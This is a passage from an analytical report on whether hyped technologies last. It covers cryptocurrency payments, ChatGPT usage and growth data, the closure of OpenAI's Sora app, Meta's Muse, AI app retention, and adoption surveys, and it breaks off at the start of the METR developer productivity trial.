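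Artemis and the consultancy McKinsey tried to remove this activity and estimated actual payments at about $390 billion a year. That is just over 1% of the raw total, and more than half of it was between businesses. Such estimates require guesses about who owns each wallet, so the figure could be quite inaccurate. Even if actual payments were ten times higher, they would make up just over a tenth of the raw total.

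### Illicit payments

Criminals were early users of bitcoin and still use it. Silk Road, an online drugs market that the FBI closed in October 2013, took payment only in bitcoin. Ransomware gangs now routinely demand cryptocurrency to unlock a company's files. Cryptocurrency is more useful to people whom banks would turn away, because no bank can stop the payments.

The analysis firm Chainalysis estimated that illicit addresses received at least $154 billion in 2025, far more than the year before. Most of the increase came from groups and companies under international sanctions, particularly Russian ones. Stablecoins made up 84% of the total.

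Chainalysis adds that this is less than 1% of all the cryptocurrency activity it could attribute, a percentage that defenders of the industry often repeat. Much of that activity is trading and internal transfers rather than payments, so illicit use must be a considerably higher share of real payments. Dividing $154 billion by $390 billion wouldn't give that share, because the $154 billion includes transfers that the $390 billion would exclude.

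Illicit payments are a lasting use of cryptocurrency by any definition, and they clearly benefit offenders while harming their victims. Usage charts include ransoms and remittances in the same total.

### Whether the uses are in proportion to the hype

Critics can point out that bitcoin was promised as a form of cash, yet seventeen years after the network began, hardly anyone uses it that way, even where a government paid people to try. Most owners hold it because they hope to sell it for more. Bitcoin pays no interest and earns no profits, so holders as a group can take out only what later buyers put in, minus what goes to miners. Miners currently create about 450 bitcoins a day. If they sell those coins at $80,000 each, buyers must put in about $13 billion of new money a year to keep the price steady. One holder's gain is therefore not a benefit to society in the way that a faster payment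 is. Many countries have also built quick, cheap payment systems without a blockchain, including El Salvador's Transfer365.

Defenders reply that most of the same objections apply to gold. It pays no income either, and its price is far above what industrial demand alone would support, yet people have found it worth owning for thousands of years. Some holders value an asset that no government can easily print or seize, and it is useful to them even if they don't spend it. American surveys are also a poor measure of the benefits, since most Americans have a bank account and a currency that people elsewhere are eager to hold. A Turkish shopkeeper whose savings kept their value in 2022 gained a benefit that someone with a good bank would hardly notice.

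The case for lasting usefulness is stronger for stablecoins than for bitcoin, and hype may even have helped make stablecoins useful. Traders in the early booms wanted a digital dollar, and the money they brought in paid for many of the exchanges, wallets and networks that families now use to send remittances. This order of events fits the view that hype can cause usefulness, but it's less clear that the booms were necessary. Banks and phone companies might have offered cheap dollar transfers anyway, and some of the talent and money that went into NFTs might have helped them do it sooner.

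But stablecoins, perhaps sensibly, bring back the trusted third party that Nakamoto wanted to eliminate. Their users have to trust a company to hold the reserves, and the main issuers can freeze tokens at the request of the police. A forecaster in 2013 would have been wrong to expect people to stop using banks for everyday payments, but right to expect a lasting demand for speculative coins and for dollars outside the banking system.

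On present figures, the critics have the better case that the attention was out of proportion to the use. Real stablecoin payments, at $390 billion a year, are a tiny part of the world's payments, and most of the attention went to coins whose prices could rise. The defenders are right that the remaining uses are not trivial. Their value depends on what people would otherwise have done, which neither transfer volumes nor the price of bitcoin can measure. A useful study would follow people in high-inflation countries who gained access to stablecoins at different times, and compare their savings and transfer costs with those of similar people who still relied on cash, banks or informal money changers.

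## Usage records of ChatGPT, Sora and other generative AI products

ChatGPT's user numbers are easier to interpret than those of cryptocurrency apps, because people don't use ChatGPT in the hope of reselling something at a higher price. OpenAI released the chatbot, which answers questions and writes text on request, on 30 November 2022. By late 2026, more than a billion people used it every week. OpenAI's video app Sora reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT did, but it closed after less than seven months.

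### Who uses ChatGPT, and for what

The most detailed record of ChatGPT's use is *How People Use ChatGPT*, a working paper by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), published by the US National Bureau of Economic Research. It covers the consumer product from its launch to July 2025, by which time about 10% of the world's adults had adopted it. eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document* (2025), a summary of the paper, lists totals of more than 700 million weekly users and 2.5 billion messages a day. That averages three to four messages a day per weekly user.

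OpenAI supplied the data, and its economists wrote the paper with David Deming of Harvard. Outside firms that estimate web traffic also find ChatGPT far ahead of its rivals, so the user count is unlikely to be badly wrong. But outsiders can't check what OpenAI reports about the content of the messages.

OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports on a sample of 1.5 million conversations. Software removed personal details, and language models then sorted each message into categories, such as work or non-work, without the researchers reading the messages. About three quarters of the conversations were requests for practical guidance, information or help with writing.

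The share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to more than 70% a year later. Work messages also more than tripled over that year, but non-work messages grew about eightfold, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*. For every 100 messages sent in June 2024, 47 were for work. A year later, the total would be about 580, with nearly 160 for work.

The non-work share has since fallen somewhat, to 62.7% in newer OpenAI data cited in *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026). The study also analysed Australian conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats that people agreed to share in return for free access to a chatbot. Only 38.9% of those conversations were unrelated to work. Volunteers for a research project are probably not typical users, and the difference of 24 percentage points suggests that the choice of sample greatly affects the measured share.

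OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers only accounts that individuals manage. It leaves out company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. OpenAI acknowledges that the data therefore probably understate business and technical use.

Automatic sorting also works better for some categories than for others. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a separate study with the same title, covers conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Its researchers checked their software against 194 conversations that people had labelled by hand as work, coursework or personal use. The agreement score was 0.82, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the user's intent, such as asking a question or expressing a feeling, the score was only 0.55. The software's self-expression labels were correct 35% of the time. OpenAI used different software, but its estimate that 11% of messages are self-expression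 is probably less reliable than its split between work and everything else.

### Growth up to late 2026

ChatGPT has kept growing since the NBER paper, though not steadily.

| Date | Weekly users of ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | over 700 million |
| February 2026 | over 900 million |
| Late July 2026 | almost 1 billion |
| November 2026 | 1.2 billion |

In July 2026, Darth Sahara's *ChatGPT штурмует отметку в 1 млрд пользователей в неделю* (2026) reported that ChatGPT was approaching a billion weekly users, seven months later than OpenAI had planned. Growth then picked up, with a gain of 200 million in two months according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), which summarises an interview with the head of the consumer product. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, citing Bloomberg, reports that more than 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, or roughly one in twelve of its more than 1.2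 billion weekly users.

The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* compares ChatGPT's growth with that of Facebook, which took eight and a half years to reach a billion users. The comparison exaggerates how much more attractive ChatGPT was, because far more people had smartphones and fast connections in the 2020s than in Facebook's early years. Still, most crazes end long before four years have passed, and ChatGPT was adding users faster in its fourth year than in the months before.

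Weekly user counts don't distinguish people who ask ChatGPT one question a week from people who use it all day. *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps* (Moore, 2026) describes consumer use in the United States as wide but not deep. Nearly half of American consumers report using AI, but only a quarter use it daily, and in August 2026 only 4.5% had a paid personal subscription to ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. The top 10% of spenders accounted for about half of spending. Moore works for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, so has little reason to play down their success.

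Few people pay for ChatGPT, which suggests that a typical user would miss it less than the total of 1.2 billion might lead one to expect. The survey in which the median user would give up all chatbots for a month for about $11 suggests the same. People who don't pay may still benefit, because the free version may be all that most of them need.

### Whether the people who joined stayed

Cohort data are more useful here than totals. In the NBER paper, cohorts of users sent more messages over time, which OpenAI attributes to better models and to people finding new uses. Messages from the earliest users declined somewhat in 2023, but started growing again in late 2024 and later passed their old peak. If these users had tired of a novelty, their use would not normally recover like this.

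In the last quarter of the study's data, all the growth in messages came from people who had joined since April 2025, so the increase among established users may have paused.

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, users sent 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The sample contained accounts opened between 15 October 2025 and 1 May 2026, and the records stopped at the end of May. Only people who joined in the first six or seven weeks of that period could have reached six months, so the result doesn't show how usage changed among people who joined in, say, 2023.

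Neither result is a retention rate. Suppose ten people each send 10 messages in their first month, then five quit and the other five send 30 each. The average across all ten rises 50%, from 10 to 15, although half the users have left. OpenAI excludes people who send nothing for 28 days after opening an account, and doesn't explain whether those who quit later count as zero or drop out of the average. If they drop out, the average could rise by 50% however many people left.

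The data show that a large group of users found more to do with ChatGPT the longer they had it. To tell whether most people who try ChatGPT become regular users, we would need a table showing the share of users still active a year after joining, listed by the month they joined.

### The traffic dip of 2023

The web analytics firm Similarweb estimated that monthly visits to ChatGPT's website fell by about a fifth between May and August 2023. They fell by 9.7% in June, the first monthly decline since the launch, by about as much again in July, and by 3.2% in August, to 1.43 billion. Many people thought that summer that ChatGPT's popularity had already peaked.

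The Washington Post reported in July that the decline was shaking faith in an AI revolution. The obvious explanation was that the novelty had worn off. Some observers pointed out that schools and universities had closed for the summer, so students no longer needed help with homework. OpenAI had also released an iPhone app in May, and people who switched to it were no longer counted as website visitors, even if they used ChatGPT more than before. Some people may have left for rivals such as Microsoft's Bing, which offered a free chatbot built on the same technology.

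These explanations lead to different predictions. If students had caused the drop, visits should have recovered in the autumn, starting in countries where term begins early. American visits rose in August, when many schools there reopen. Similarweb noted that the share of younger visitors had fallen over the summer and was starting to recover. Worldwide traffic rose again in the autumn, and in November OpenAI announced that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users.

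Commentators who thought the novelty had worn off were partly right, since the earliest users did send fewer messages that year. But they mistook a three-month decline for the start of a collapse. Website traffic was also a poor measure of use once the product was available as an app. The summer of 2023 would be a very shallow trough on Gartner's curve, and weekly users have since grown twelvefold from the November figure.

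### The image crazes of 2025

ChatGPT's popularity surged again in March 2025, when OpenAI added a much better image generator and people used it to redraw family photos in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that a million people had joined in one hour. Brad Lightcap, then its chief operating officer, said in early April that more than 130 million users had made over 700 million images in just over a week.

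The average ChatGPT user still makes about as many images as at the height of the Ghibli craze, which had looked like a repeat of Prisma. ClawBeat reports that ChatGPT users were making 1.5 billion images a week by November 2026. With 1.2 billion weekly users, that is about 1.25 images each a week. During the craze, when ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, the rate was between 1.1 and 1.4, depending on whether the 700 million images made then are counted over nine days or seven.

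One reason may be that the same tool that redraws a photo can also make a party invitation, a diagram or a picture for a school project. The image generator is also part of a product that people open for other reasons, as Snapchat's Lenses are. The average could be misleading, though, if a small number of heavy users make most of the images or if ChatGPT now produces several versions of a picture instead of one.

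Google had a similar success in late summer with Nano Banana, an image editor in its Gemini chatbot. eMarketer's *Sora's rise hints at future where AI content fuels the social feed* reports that the feature helped Gemini reach the top of Apple's App Store. Google reported 450 million monthly Gemini users in July 2025 and 650 million in October.

It's harder to tell whether the people who joined for the image tools stayed. ChatGPT's weekly users rose from about 500 million in March 2025 to 700 million in July, and neither product shrank after its craze, but other newcomers could have replaced any who left. Google was also promoting Gemini on Android phones and giving students free subscriptions, so Gemini's 200 million newcomers can't all be attributed to image editing. To find out whether people stayed, the companies would have to compare retention among those who joined in the week of a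 craze with retention among those who joined a month earlier, and neither has published that comparison.

The answer matters to anyone who thinks of a craze as free advertising. a16z's *Do You Have Lightning In a Bottle?* (2023), a guide for founders of social apps, accepts that their growth is often spiky and argues that they need excellent retention to keep the people a viral moment brings in. (The name a16z is short for Andreessen Horowitz.)

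### Sora's seven months

OpenAI launched the Sora app on 30 September 2025. Users typed a description and got a ten-second video with sound a few minutes later. They could put their own faces, or their friends', into the scene and share the results in a feed much like TikTok's. OpenAI called the new model its flagship for video and audio in the launch announcement, *Sora 2 is here* (2025).

Only people with an iPhone and an invitation could use Sora at first, but it reached the top of the App Store after four days and a million downloads after five. The analyst newsletter Stratechery had been fairly unenthusiastic about Sora, but *Sora, AI Bicycles, and Meta Disruption* revised that view, partly because of the app's place in the charts. Altman compared the launch with ChatGPT's.

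Broderick and Bumas, in *OpenAI's Sora 2 started off scorching hot. Things have slowed down since*, give monthly downloads from Appfigures:

| Month in 2025 | iPhone | Android | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| October | 2.7 million | not available | 2.7 million |
| November | 1.9 million | 1.4 million | 3.3 million |
| December | 1.5 million | 1.7 million | 3.2 million |

The iPhone column shows that interest in Sora was already falling before the Android version arrived in early November. Sora gained about 200,000 iPhone users a day in its first five days, but only about 63,000 a day for the rest of October. The total did not show this decline until the end of the year because it included the new Android users.

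The December figure is disputed. TechCrunch, also using Appfigures data, reported that downloads fell by 32% in December and another 45% in January, to 1.2 million. Those percentages imply about 2.2 million downloads in December and 3.2 million in November. Appfigures may have revised its estimates between the two articles. January's downloads were more than 60% below either November figure.

Downloads of a successful product also fall when most of its potential users already have it, but Sora was far from that point. TikTok still had more than 18 million downloads in December, years after nearly everyone had heard of it.

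The number of Sora users also fell. In *The Sudden Fall of OpenAI's Most Hyped Product Since ChatGPT*, a Wall Street Journal investigation, Jin and Toonkel (2026) cite Similarweb estimates that Sora peaked at about a million users worldwide soon after the launch and then fell to fewer than 500,000. Sacra's *Why Sora failed* gives about 5 million monthly users. The two figures are compatible if Similarweb counted daily users.

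The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that only 2% of people still used Sora seven days after installing it and 1% after 30 days. In *New data shows losing 80% of mobile users is normal*, Chen used data from more than 125 million phones to argue that ordinary apps also lose most of the people who try them, but Sora lost nearly all of them within a week. Many of its first users had gone to some trouble to get an invitation, so they should have been keener than average.

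Sora videos also lost viewers on other platforms. Accounts that reposted them on Instagram and YouTube got millions of views in the first week or two, but one of the popular Instagram accounts gave up after a few weeks. In the first half of December, only 20 YouTube videos tagged as Sora's reached a million views.

### Why OpenAI closed it

OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would close Sora, and the app stopped working on 26 April. Fading interest and the cost of computing are the two main explanations.

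Sora was expensive to run because generating video takes a lot of computing. Jin and Toonkel, citing a person familiar with the matter, report that it was losing about $1 million a day. Sacra's estimate is much higher, at $15 million a day, with each ten-second clip costing about $1.30 and occupying a graphics chip for 40 minutes. At that price, $15 million would pay for more than 11 million clips a day. Even at the peak of a million users, each would have had to make 11 or 12 clips a day, and many people only watched. The lower figure is far more plausible, but it still comes to about $2 a day for each of the remaining 500,000 users, or $60 a month, when a standard ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month.

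Money may have mattered less than computing power in OpenAI's decision to discontinue Sora. OpenAI was about to finish a new model, code-named Spud, and needed computers to run the programming and business products it planned to build on it. Its rival Anthropic was winning over software engineers, and OpenAI wanted to catch up. Tangermann, in *Slopped Out*, concludes from the Journal's report that OpenAI dropped Sora because computing power was scarce, not because of the bills or the complaints about copyright. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* similarly reports that the company wanted to narrow its focus and that Sora was using a lot of computing power.

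The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day* also mentions falling use, copyright trouble and worries inside OpenAI that low-quality videos would damage its reputation, but treats competition from Anthropic as the deciding factor. AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) describes complaints about realistic fake videos of real people, including Martin Luther King Jr. and Michael Jackson. OpenAI restricted such videos only after families and an actors' union objected.

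Fading interest and cost are hard to separate as reasons for Sora's closure, because OpenAI had to decide which use of each chip was worth most. If Sora had been growing like ChatGPT, OpenAI would surely have found the chips, or sold advertising to pay for them. It could also have left a shrinking app running for years, as Prisma Labs did with Prisma, if videos had been as cheap to produce as text. On this view, Sora became a candidate for closure because people were losing interest, and OpenAI closed it so soon because of the cost.

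But OpenAI dropped more than the app. It also abandoned its plan to keep selling video generation inside ChatGPT. It was weeks away from licensing Sora to film studios, and had begun trials of a version for companies such as Disney, which had agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. Many Disney executives learned of the closure less than an hour before the announcement, and the investment never went ahead. The shortage of chips explains the end of the professional version better than consumers' boredom does, because OpenAI abandoned that version before anyone could buy it.

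Sora may yet survive as a tool for professional film-makers. In October 2026, The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* reported that OpenAI was in talks about bringing the model back. According to 智东西's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026), which draws on that report, a start-up would adapt the model and sell it to film-makers, and OpenAI would get shares in the company. The start-up's founders are the former Hollywood executive Jeffrey Katzenberg, the investor Sujay Jaswa and Bill Peebles, who had led the Sora project. The two sides had not settled whether the start-up would receive the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. *OpenAI May Bring Back Sora Through Hollywood Startup for Professional Filmmakers* (Negi, 2026) points out that the comeback would not necessarily be for everyday users.

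The negotiation is still under way. If it succeeds, Sora will have a lasting use quite different from the social network that OpenAI advertised. Prisma's makers also tried to turn a consumer craze into a business selling to companies, but they failed.

### Muse and the retention of AI apps

A year after Sora, Meta had an even faster launch with Muse, an AI agent that can do tasks such as answering Facebook Marketplace buyers' messages. It came out in the United States and Canada on 8 September 2026. Hutchinson's *Meta's Muse app surpasses 5M downloads and 3M weekly users* (2026) reported those totals on 1 October. By its fortieth day, Muse had an estimated 10.2 million American downloads, according to Sensor Tower figures in EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026). Only 11 other apps had passed 10 million that quickly, and most were games.

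IT之家's *Meta AI助手Muse上线40天美国下载量破千万，仅11款应用曾达成该纪录* (2026) compares Muse's US downloads with those of its rivals over each app's first 40 days. ChatGPT had 3.7 million, Grok about 500,000 and Claude about 200,000. The comparison strongly favors Muse because ChatGPT's app came out nearly six months after the website, so people already had another way to use it. Even so, the app reached about 15 million downloads worldwide in its first 40 days.

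Muse also had advertising that few other apps could get. Meta promoted it in its own apps, which have 3.6 billion daily users, and Sensor Tower estimated that 39% of the company's advertising spending in October went to Muse. In the Bass model, this advertising raises *p*, the strength of outside influences. The 10 million downloads are therefore better evidence of Meta's reach than of how much people want an AI agent.

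Retention is more informative, and here too Muse did well. About 30% of American users came back seven days after installing it, against an average of 19% for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. After 14 days, the figures were 23% and 16%. The 30% is more impressive because one would expect advertising to lower retention, since it usually attracts people with only a casual interest. But Meta can remind people about Muse every time they open Instagram.

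Muse's lead was shrinking, however. Between the seventh and fourteenth days it lost 23% of its remaining users, while its rivals lost 16% of theirs. At those weekly rates, Muse would lose its lead in about four more weeks. This is only a rough illustration, because retention curves usually flatten, but it shows why a day-90 figure would be much more useful than another download record.

Before Muse, the last app to pass 10 million American downloads that fast was Meta's Threads, in July 2023. Its history shows that both early growth and early decline can be misleading. Threads lost most of its daily users within weeks, but by August 2025 it had more than 400 million monthly users, according to Meta, which had kept promoting it through Instagram throughout.

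DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, alarmed investors in American technology companies and reached the top of the American App Store in January 2025, after news that its makers had built a strong model cheaply. TBPN Digest's *Andreessen Horowitz's Olivia Moore on top 100 consumer AI apps* (2026) reports that its use in the United States later collapsed. People were still interested in chatbots, but they already had ChatGPT, and the news that DeepSeek's model was cheap to build gave them no particular reason to switch.

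RevenueCat, which handles subscription payments for apps, has compared a much larger group of products than the famous ones discussed so far. Its 2026 report gives the share of subscribers who were still subscribed after a year as 21.1% for AI apps and 30.7% for other apps.

The comparison covers only paying customers, who are a small and unusual minority of users. It also groups very different products together as AI apps, such as avatar makers and lecture transcribers. If AI apps are more common in categories such as photo editing, where customers always leave quickly, their average retention would be lower even if AI made no difference. People may also cancel one AI app because another does the same job better, or because ChatGPT now does it for free. In that case they keep using the function after leaving the app that first sold it, as happened with camera filters.

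Some investors expect the gap to close or even reverse. Rodriguez and Immerman, also of Andreessen Horowitz, describe AI companies whose retention curves "smile", falling at first and then rising. This can happen when former customers return after a better model comes out, or when remaining customers spend more. Their main evidence is revenue from existing customers, which can grow while the number of customers shrinks, and they chose to write about promising companies. RevenueCat's average is therefore a better guide to a typical AI app than their examples, which show what the best apps can achieve.

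### ChatGPT and Lensa in their first weeks

ChatGPT and Lensa's Magic Avatars appeared within days of each other in late November 2022, and it wasn't obvious at the time which would last. ChatGPT had a million users after five days, according to Sam Altman. Lensa had about 19 million downloads in December and was earning tens of millions of dollars while ChatGPT earned nothing, so a forecast based on revenue in mid-December would have favored Lensa.

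Lensa's downloads fell by 93% from December to January, while Similarweb estimated that ChatGPT's daily visitors more than doubled to about 13 million. These measures differ, since downloads count only new users and daily visitors include people who return. If nobody had returned, 13 million visitors a day would have added up to about 400 million people over the month. The bank UBS estimated January's total at 100 million, which suggests that many people came back.

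The two estimates together suggest that people used ChatGPT on roughly four days each in January, on average. Thirteen million visitors a day for 31 days makes about 400 million daily visits, spread across 100 million people. Someone who had already bought a set of avatars from Lensa had little reason to return that often.

By the end of its second month, ChatGPT was clearly a different kind of success, but it's less clear that anything showed this in the first week. The speed at which it reached its first million didn't, because Sora was even faster. Seven-day retention might have, if somebody had published it. Sensor Tower's 2% for Sora is so far below the 19% average for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok that even a large error in either figure would leave a gap. However, those figures come from different years, and ChatGPT's retention in December 2022 may well have been lower than it is now.

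The products also differed early on in the range of requests they received. Lensa did one thing, while people asked ChatGPT for poems, computer code, recipes and school essays within days of its release. Someone who was disappointed with a poem might still come back for help with a spreadsheet. Sora could also make a video of almost anything, but all those videos met the same need, to be amused for a few seconds, and TikTok already met it for free and with less waiting. Counting the separate needs that brought each person back would probably have distinguished the three products better than counting sign-ups.

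### What usage records leave out

Usage records don't measure how much people benefit from a product. Someone might send ChatGPT twenty messages in a row because it is helping them plan a wedding, or because it keeps getting the same sum wrong. A better model might give the right answer in its first reply and so reduce the number of messages. Growth in messages per person is therefore only weak evidence that people are getting more out of the product.

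Adding a survey of the users helps, but only to a limited extent. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) followed heavy users of the voice feature over time. It included anyone who ranked among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on any one day, so tracking began only after a person's use had become heavy. Lonely people may talk to ChatGPT a great deal, and talking to it that much may also make people lonely. Such records can't easily separate these two effects, so an experiment is needed.

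Usage figures can also include people who never chose to use AI. Anyone who searches on Google may get an AI summary above the results without asking for it, and Meta has built its assistant into WhatsApp and Instagram. The companies can count these people as AI users even if they scroll past the summary or tap the assistant's button by accident. A fairer test is whether people turn the feature off when they can, or look for it after it disappears.

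The public data omit much of what people do with AI. Moore's rankings use website visits and phone apps, so they miss most desktop programs and the agents that work inside other companies' messaging services. To address this, she included card payment data in 2026, which added dozens of products absent from the other lists. The same edition removed products designed mainly for sexual content, though Moore said this did not reflect lower demand. Many employees use AI through their employer's account, which the consumer records exclude, so someone who moves from a personal account to a company one appears to have quit.

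## Surveys and experiments on whether generative AI helps its users

Unlike usage records, surveys can cover people who don't use AI, and experiments can test whether users would have managed just as well without it by comparing people who have AI with similar people who don't. In surveys, users are much more likely to say that AI helps them than that it hurts them. Experimental results vary more, from large gains to clear losses.

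### How many people use generative AI

The share of people who "use AI" can nearly double depending on whether a survey asks about any past use or weekly use. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) surveyed people in six countries, including Japan, Argentina and the United States. It found that 61% had used a standalone AI tool such as ChatGPT at some point, but only 34% used one weekly. The larger figure includes people who tried a tool once and never used it again.

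A year earlier, the two figures were 40% and 18%, so weekly users rose from 45% to 56% of everyone who had ever tried AI. If most of the growth had come from people trying it once out of curiosity, that proportion would have fallen.

*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) gives quarterly survey results for US adults aged 18 to 64. It measures current use of generative AI, not whether people have ever used it. Two companion series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Outside of Work* (2026) and *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Use Last Week Outside of Work* (2026), cover personal use. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) covers a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults of all ages.

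| What the survey measured | Who answered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use generative AI for any purpose | Americans aged 18–64, second quarter of 2026 | 61.8% |
| Use it outside work | the same | 54.8% |
| Used it outside work last week | the same | 47.9% |
| Use chatbots at all | all American adults, February 2026 | about half |
| Use chatbots daily | the same | 24% |

About 87% of people who say they use AI in their own time had used it in the previous week (47.9 divided by 54.8), up from 83% a year earlier. Daily use is much less common. Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026) reports that, besides these daily users, 25% of adults use chatbots several times a week or less and 51% never use them.

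Age explains most of the gap between Pew's total and the quarterly survey's higher figure of 57.9% for the same period. Roughly three quarters of Americans aged 65 and over never use chatbots. If that age group makes up 23% of adults, about 56% of younger adults must use them, close to the quarterly survey's figure. Daily use also drops with age, from 34% of people aged 30 to 49 to 7% of those 65 and over, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 3 adults under 50 say they use AI chatbots daily* (2026).

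Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026) also notes a change in Pew's question. In 2024 Pew asked whether people had "ever used" a chatbot, whereas the 2026 figure is for people who "ever use" one. Someone who tried ChatGPT once and gave up should say yes to the old question and no to the new one. The change should therefore have lowered the share of adults counted as users, but that share rose from a third to about half, so the real growth may have been larger than the figures show.

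The Phoenix Center, a think tank, cites a 2025 survey by the research organisation NORC in which 57% of American adults used generative AI for at least one personal purpose. The quarterly survey found between 46% and 50% that year from the second quarter on, even though it leaves out older people. NORC's figure may be higher because a list of possible uses jogged people's memories.

The choice of respondents can matter more than the wording. In *Generative AI in Saudi Arabia*, AlDakheel, Alshehre and colleagues (2026) report that 93% of Saudis in their survey used generative AI. But they shared the survey link openly, and many of the 330 people who chose to answer were students. People with no interest in AI probably ignored it. The American quarterly survey also recruits online, from a commercial panel, but Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) explain in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*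 that it targets and weights its roughly 5,000 respondents to match the working-age population. Its results for ChatGPT agree with those of a survey that sampled addresses at random and included people without internet access.

Workplace figures vary even more, because some count firms and others count people. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) gives three estimates for late 2025. About 18% of firms had adopted AI, 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, and 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted some form of AI. These can all be right. In a town where one firm with 900 employees uses AI and nine firms with 10 employees each don't, only 10% of firms have adopted AI, but 91% of workers are at a firm that has.

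### What people use it for, and whether they say it helps

In the Pew survey, about four in ten adults use chatbots to look things up, which is the most common use. Among employed adults, 38% use them for work tasks. A quarter or fewer of all adults use them for fun, for pictures, or for medical or diet advice, and one in ten use them for emotional support. News is still a minor use, at 13%. Press Gazette (2026) reports that weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% worldwide in a year, but did not rise in Britain or the United States.

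Three in ten American adults say chatbots help their productivity, and 5% say they hurt it. Only about half of adults use chatbots, so roughly six in ten users report a benefit. Opinion on creativity is more divided, with about 20% of adults saying chatbots help and 11% saying they hurt. Few people report any effect on their happiness or relationships.

Younger adults use AI most but are also the most likely to expect it to harm society and themselves, so regular use doesn't necessarily mean enthusiasm. Among people who don't use chatbots, six in ten give lack of interest as a major reason, and only 21% say they are at least somewhat likely to start within a year. If that 21% all started, the share of adults using chatbots would rise from about 49% to 60%.

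Bick and colleagues call adoption at work "widespread but shallow". They showed workers up to ten tasks typical of their occupation and asked which they did and which they used AI for. Two in five tasks had adoption rates above 20%, but none exceeded 70%. People doing nearly the same work often disagree about whether AI is worth using. This may be partly because AI takes some learning. People who had used it longer, or whose jobs included a task where it was popular, were more likely to use it for their other tasks.

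These survey answers correlate only weakly with company chat records (below 0.4). When software sorts OpenAI's chats into job tasks, it classifies more than 15% as editing written material, although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations that list this as a task. The software has only the text to go on, so it classifies a lawyer polishing a contract and a scientist polishing a paper as editors. The survey is probably better for finding out who uses AI for which job, but chat records don't depend on people's memories.

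### What people would accept to give it up

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors ask users how much money they would accept to go without AI for a month. This gets a more precise answer than "Does AI help you?", which is easy to answer with a vague yes. The mean was $124.50 in March 2026. Multiplying it by the number of users and by 12 gives a yearly total for the country.

Collis and Brynjolfsson published the first widely quoted estimate of Americans' total gain from generative AI in the Wall Street Journal in 2025. As quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), they estimated that Americans gained about $97 billion from it in 2024, when OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google took in roughly $7 billion from it in the United States. In slides, Collis calculates the gain as 82.3 million users × $98 a month × 12 months. Using the same method, Brynjolfsson and colleagues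 put the total at $116 billion a year in July 2025 and $172 billion in March 2026. Their latest estimate, for July 2026, is $183 billion.

The $97 billion figure for 2024 is probably too high. It seems to combine the number of users in 2024 with what users thought AI was worth in mid-2025. The slides imply a median value of a little over $3, which matches the July 2025 survey, but a smaller survey of 502 people in December 2024 found a median of $0.52.

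The $98 average also depends on how a minority answered questions about large sums. According to the slides, 55.9% of users would refuse to give up AI for $1, 42.1% for $20, 27.5% for $150 and 12.2% for $400. Connecting the slides' seven prices with straight lines gives an area of about $98 under the curve. Half of that area lies between $150 and $400, a range in which the slides give no other price. If most of the users who would give up AI for an amount in that range would accept just over $150, the average is about $79 and the national total $78 billion. If they would hold out for nearly $400, the average is $117 and the total $116 billion. The 44% of users who would give up AI for a dollar add almost nothing in either case.

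The offers are hypothetical, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that any resulting bias is likely to be similar in every survey, so the estimated growth is more reliable than the estimated level. The totals could be too low for two reasons besides the $500 cap. People may not think of the AI built into search engines and customer service when they imagine giving AI up. They might also want more than twelve times as much money to give it up for a year as for a month.

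The method works less well for AI used at work. Nearly half of the users surveyed in March 2026 used AI for their jobs, where the employer gets much of the benefit. A worker might want $200 to give up a tool that saves the company $2,000, or might want $200 mainly because colleagues would still have the tool, as with TikTok among students.

### The METR trial

Someone can also be honestly wrong about how much a tool helps. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran the best-known experiment on this, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help to improve. The programmers had worked on their project for an average of five years.

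The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, which took about two hours on average. They predicted how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for that task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. They recorded their screens, reported the time each task took, and earned $150 an hour. Every developer worked both with and without AI, so differences in skill between developers can't easily explain the result.

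The trial measured

*S* = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI not allowed) − 1

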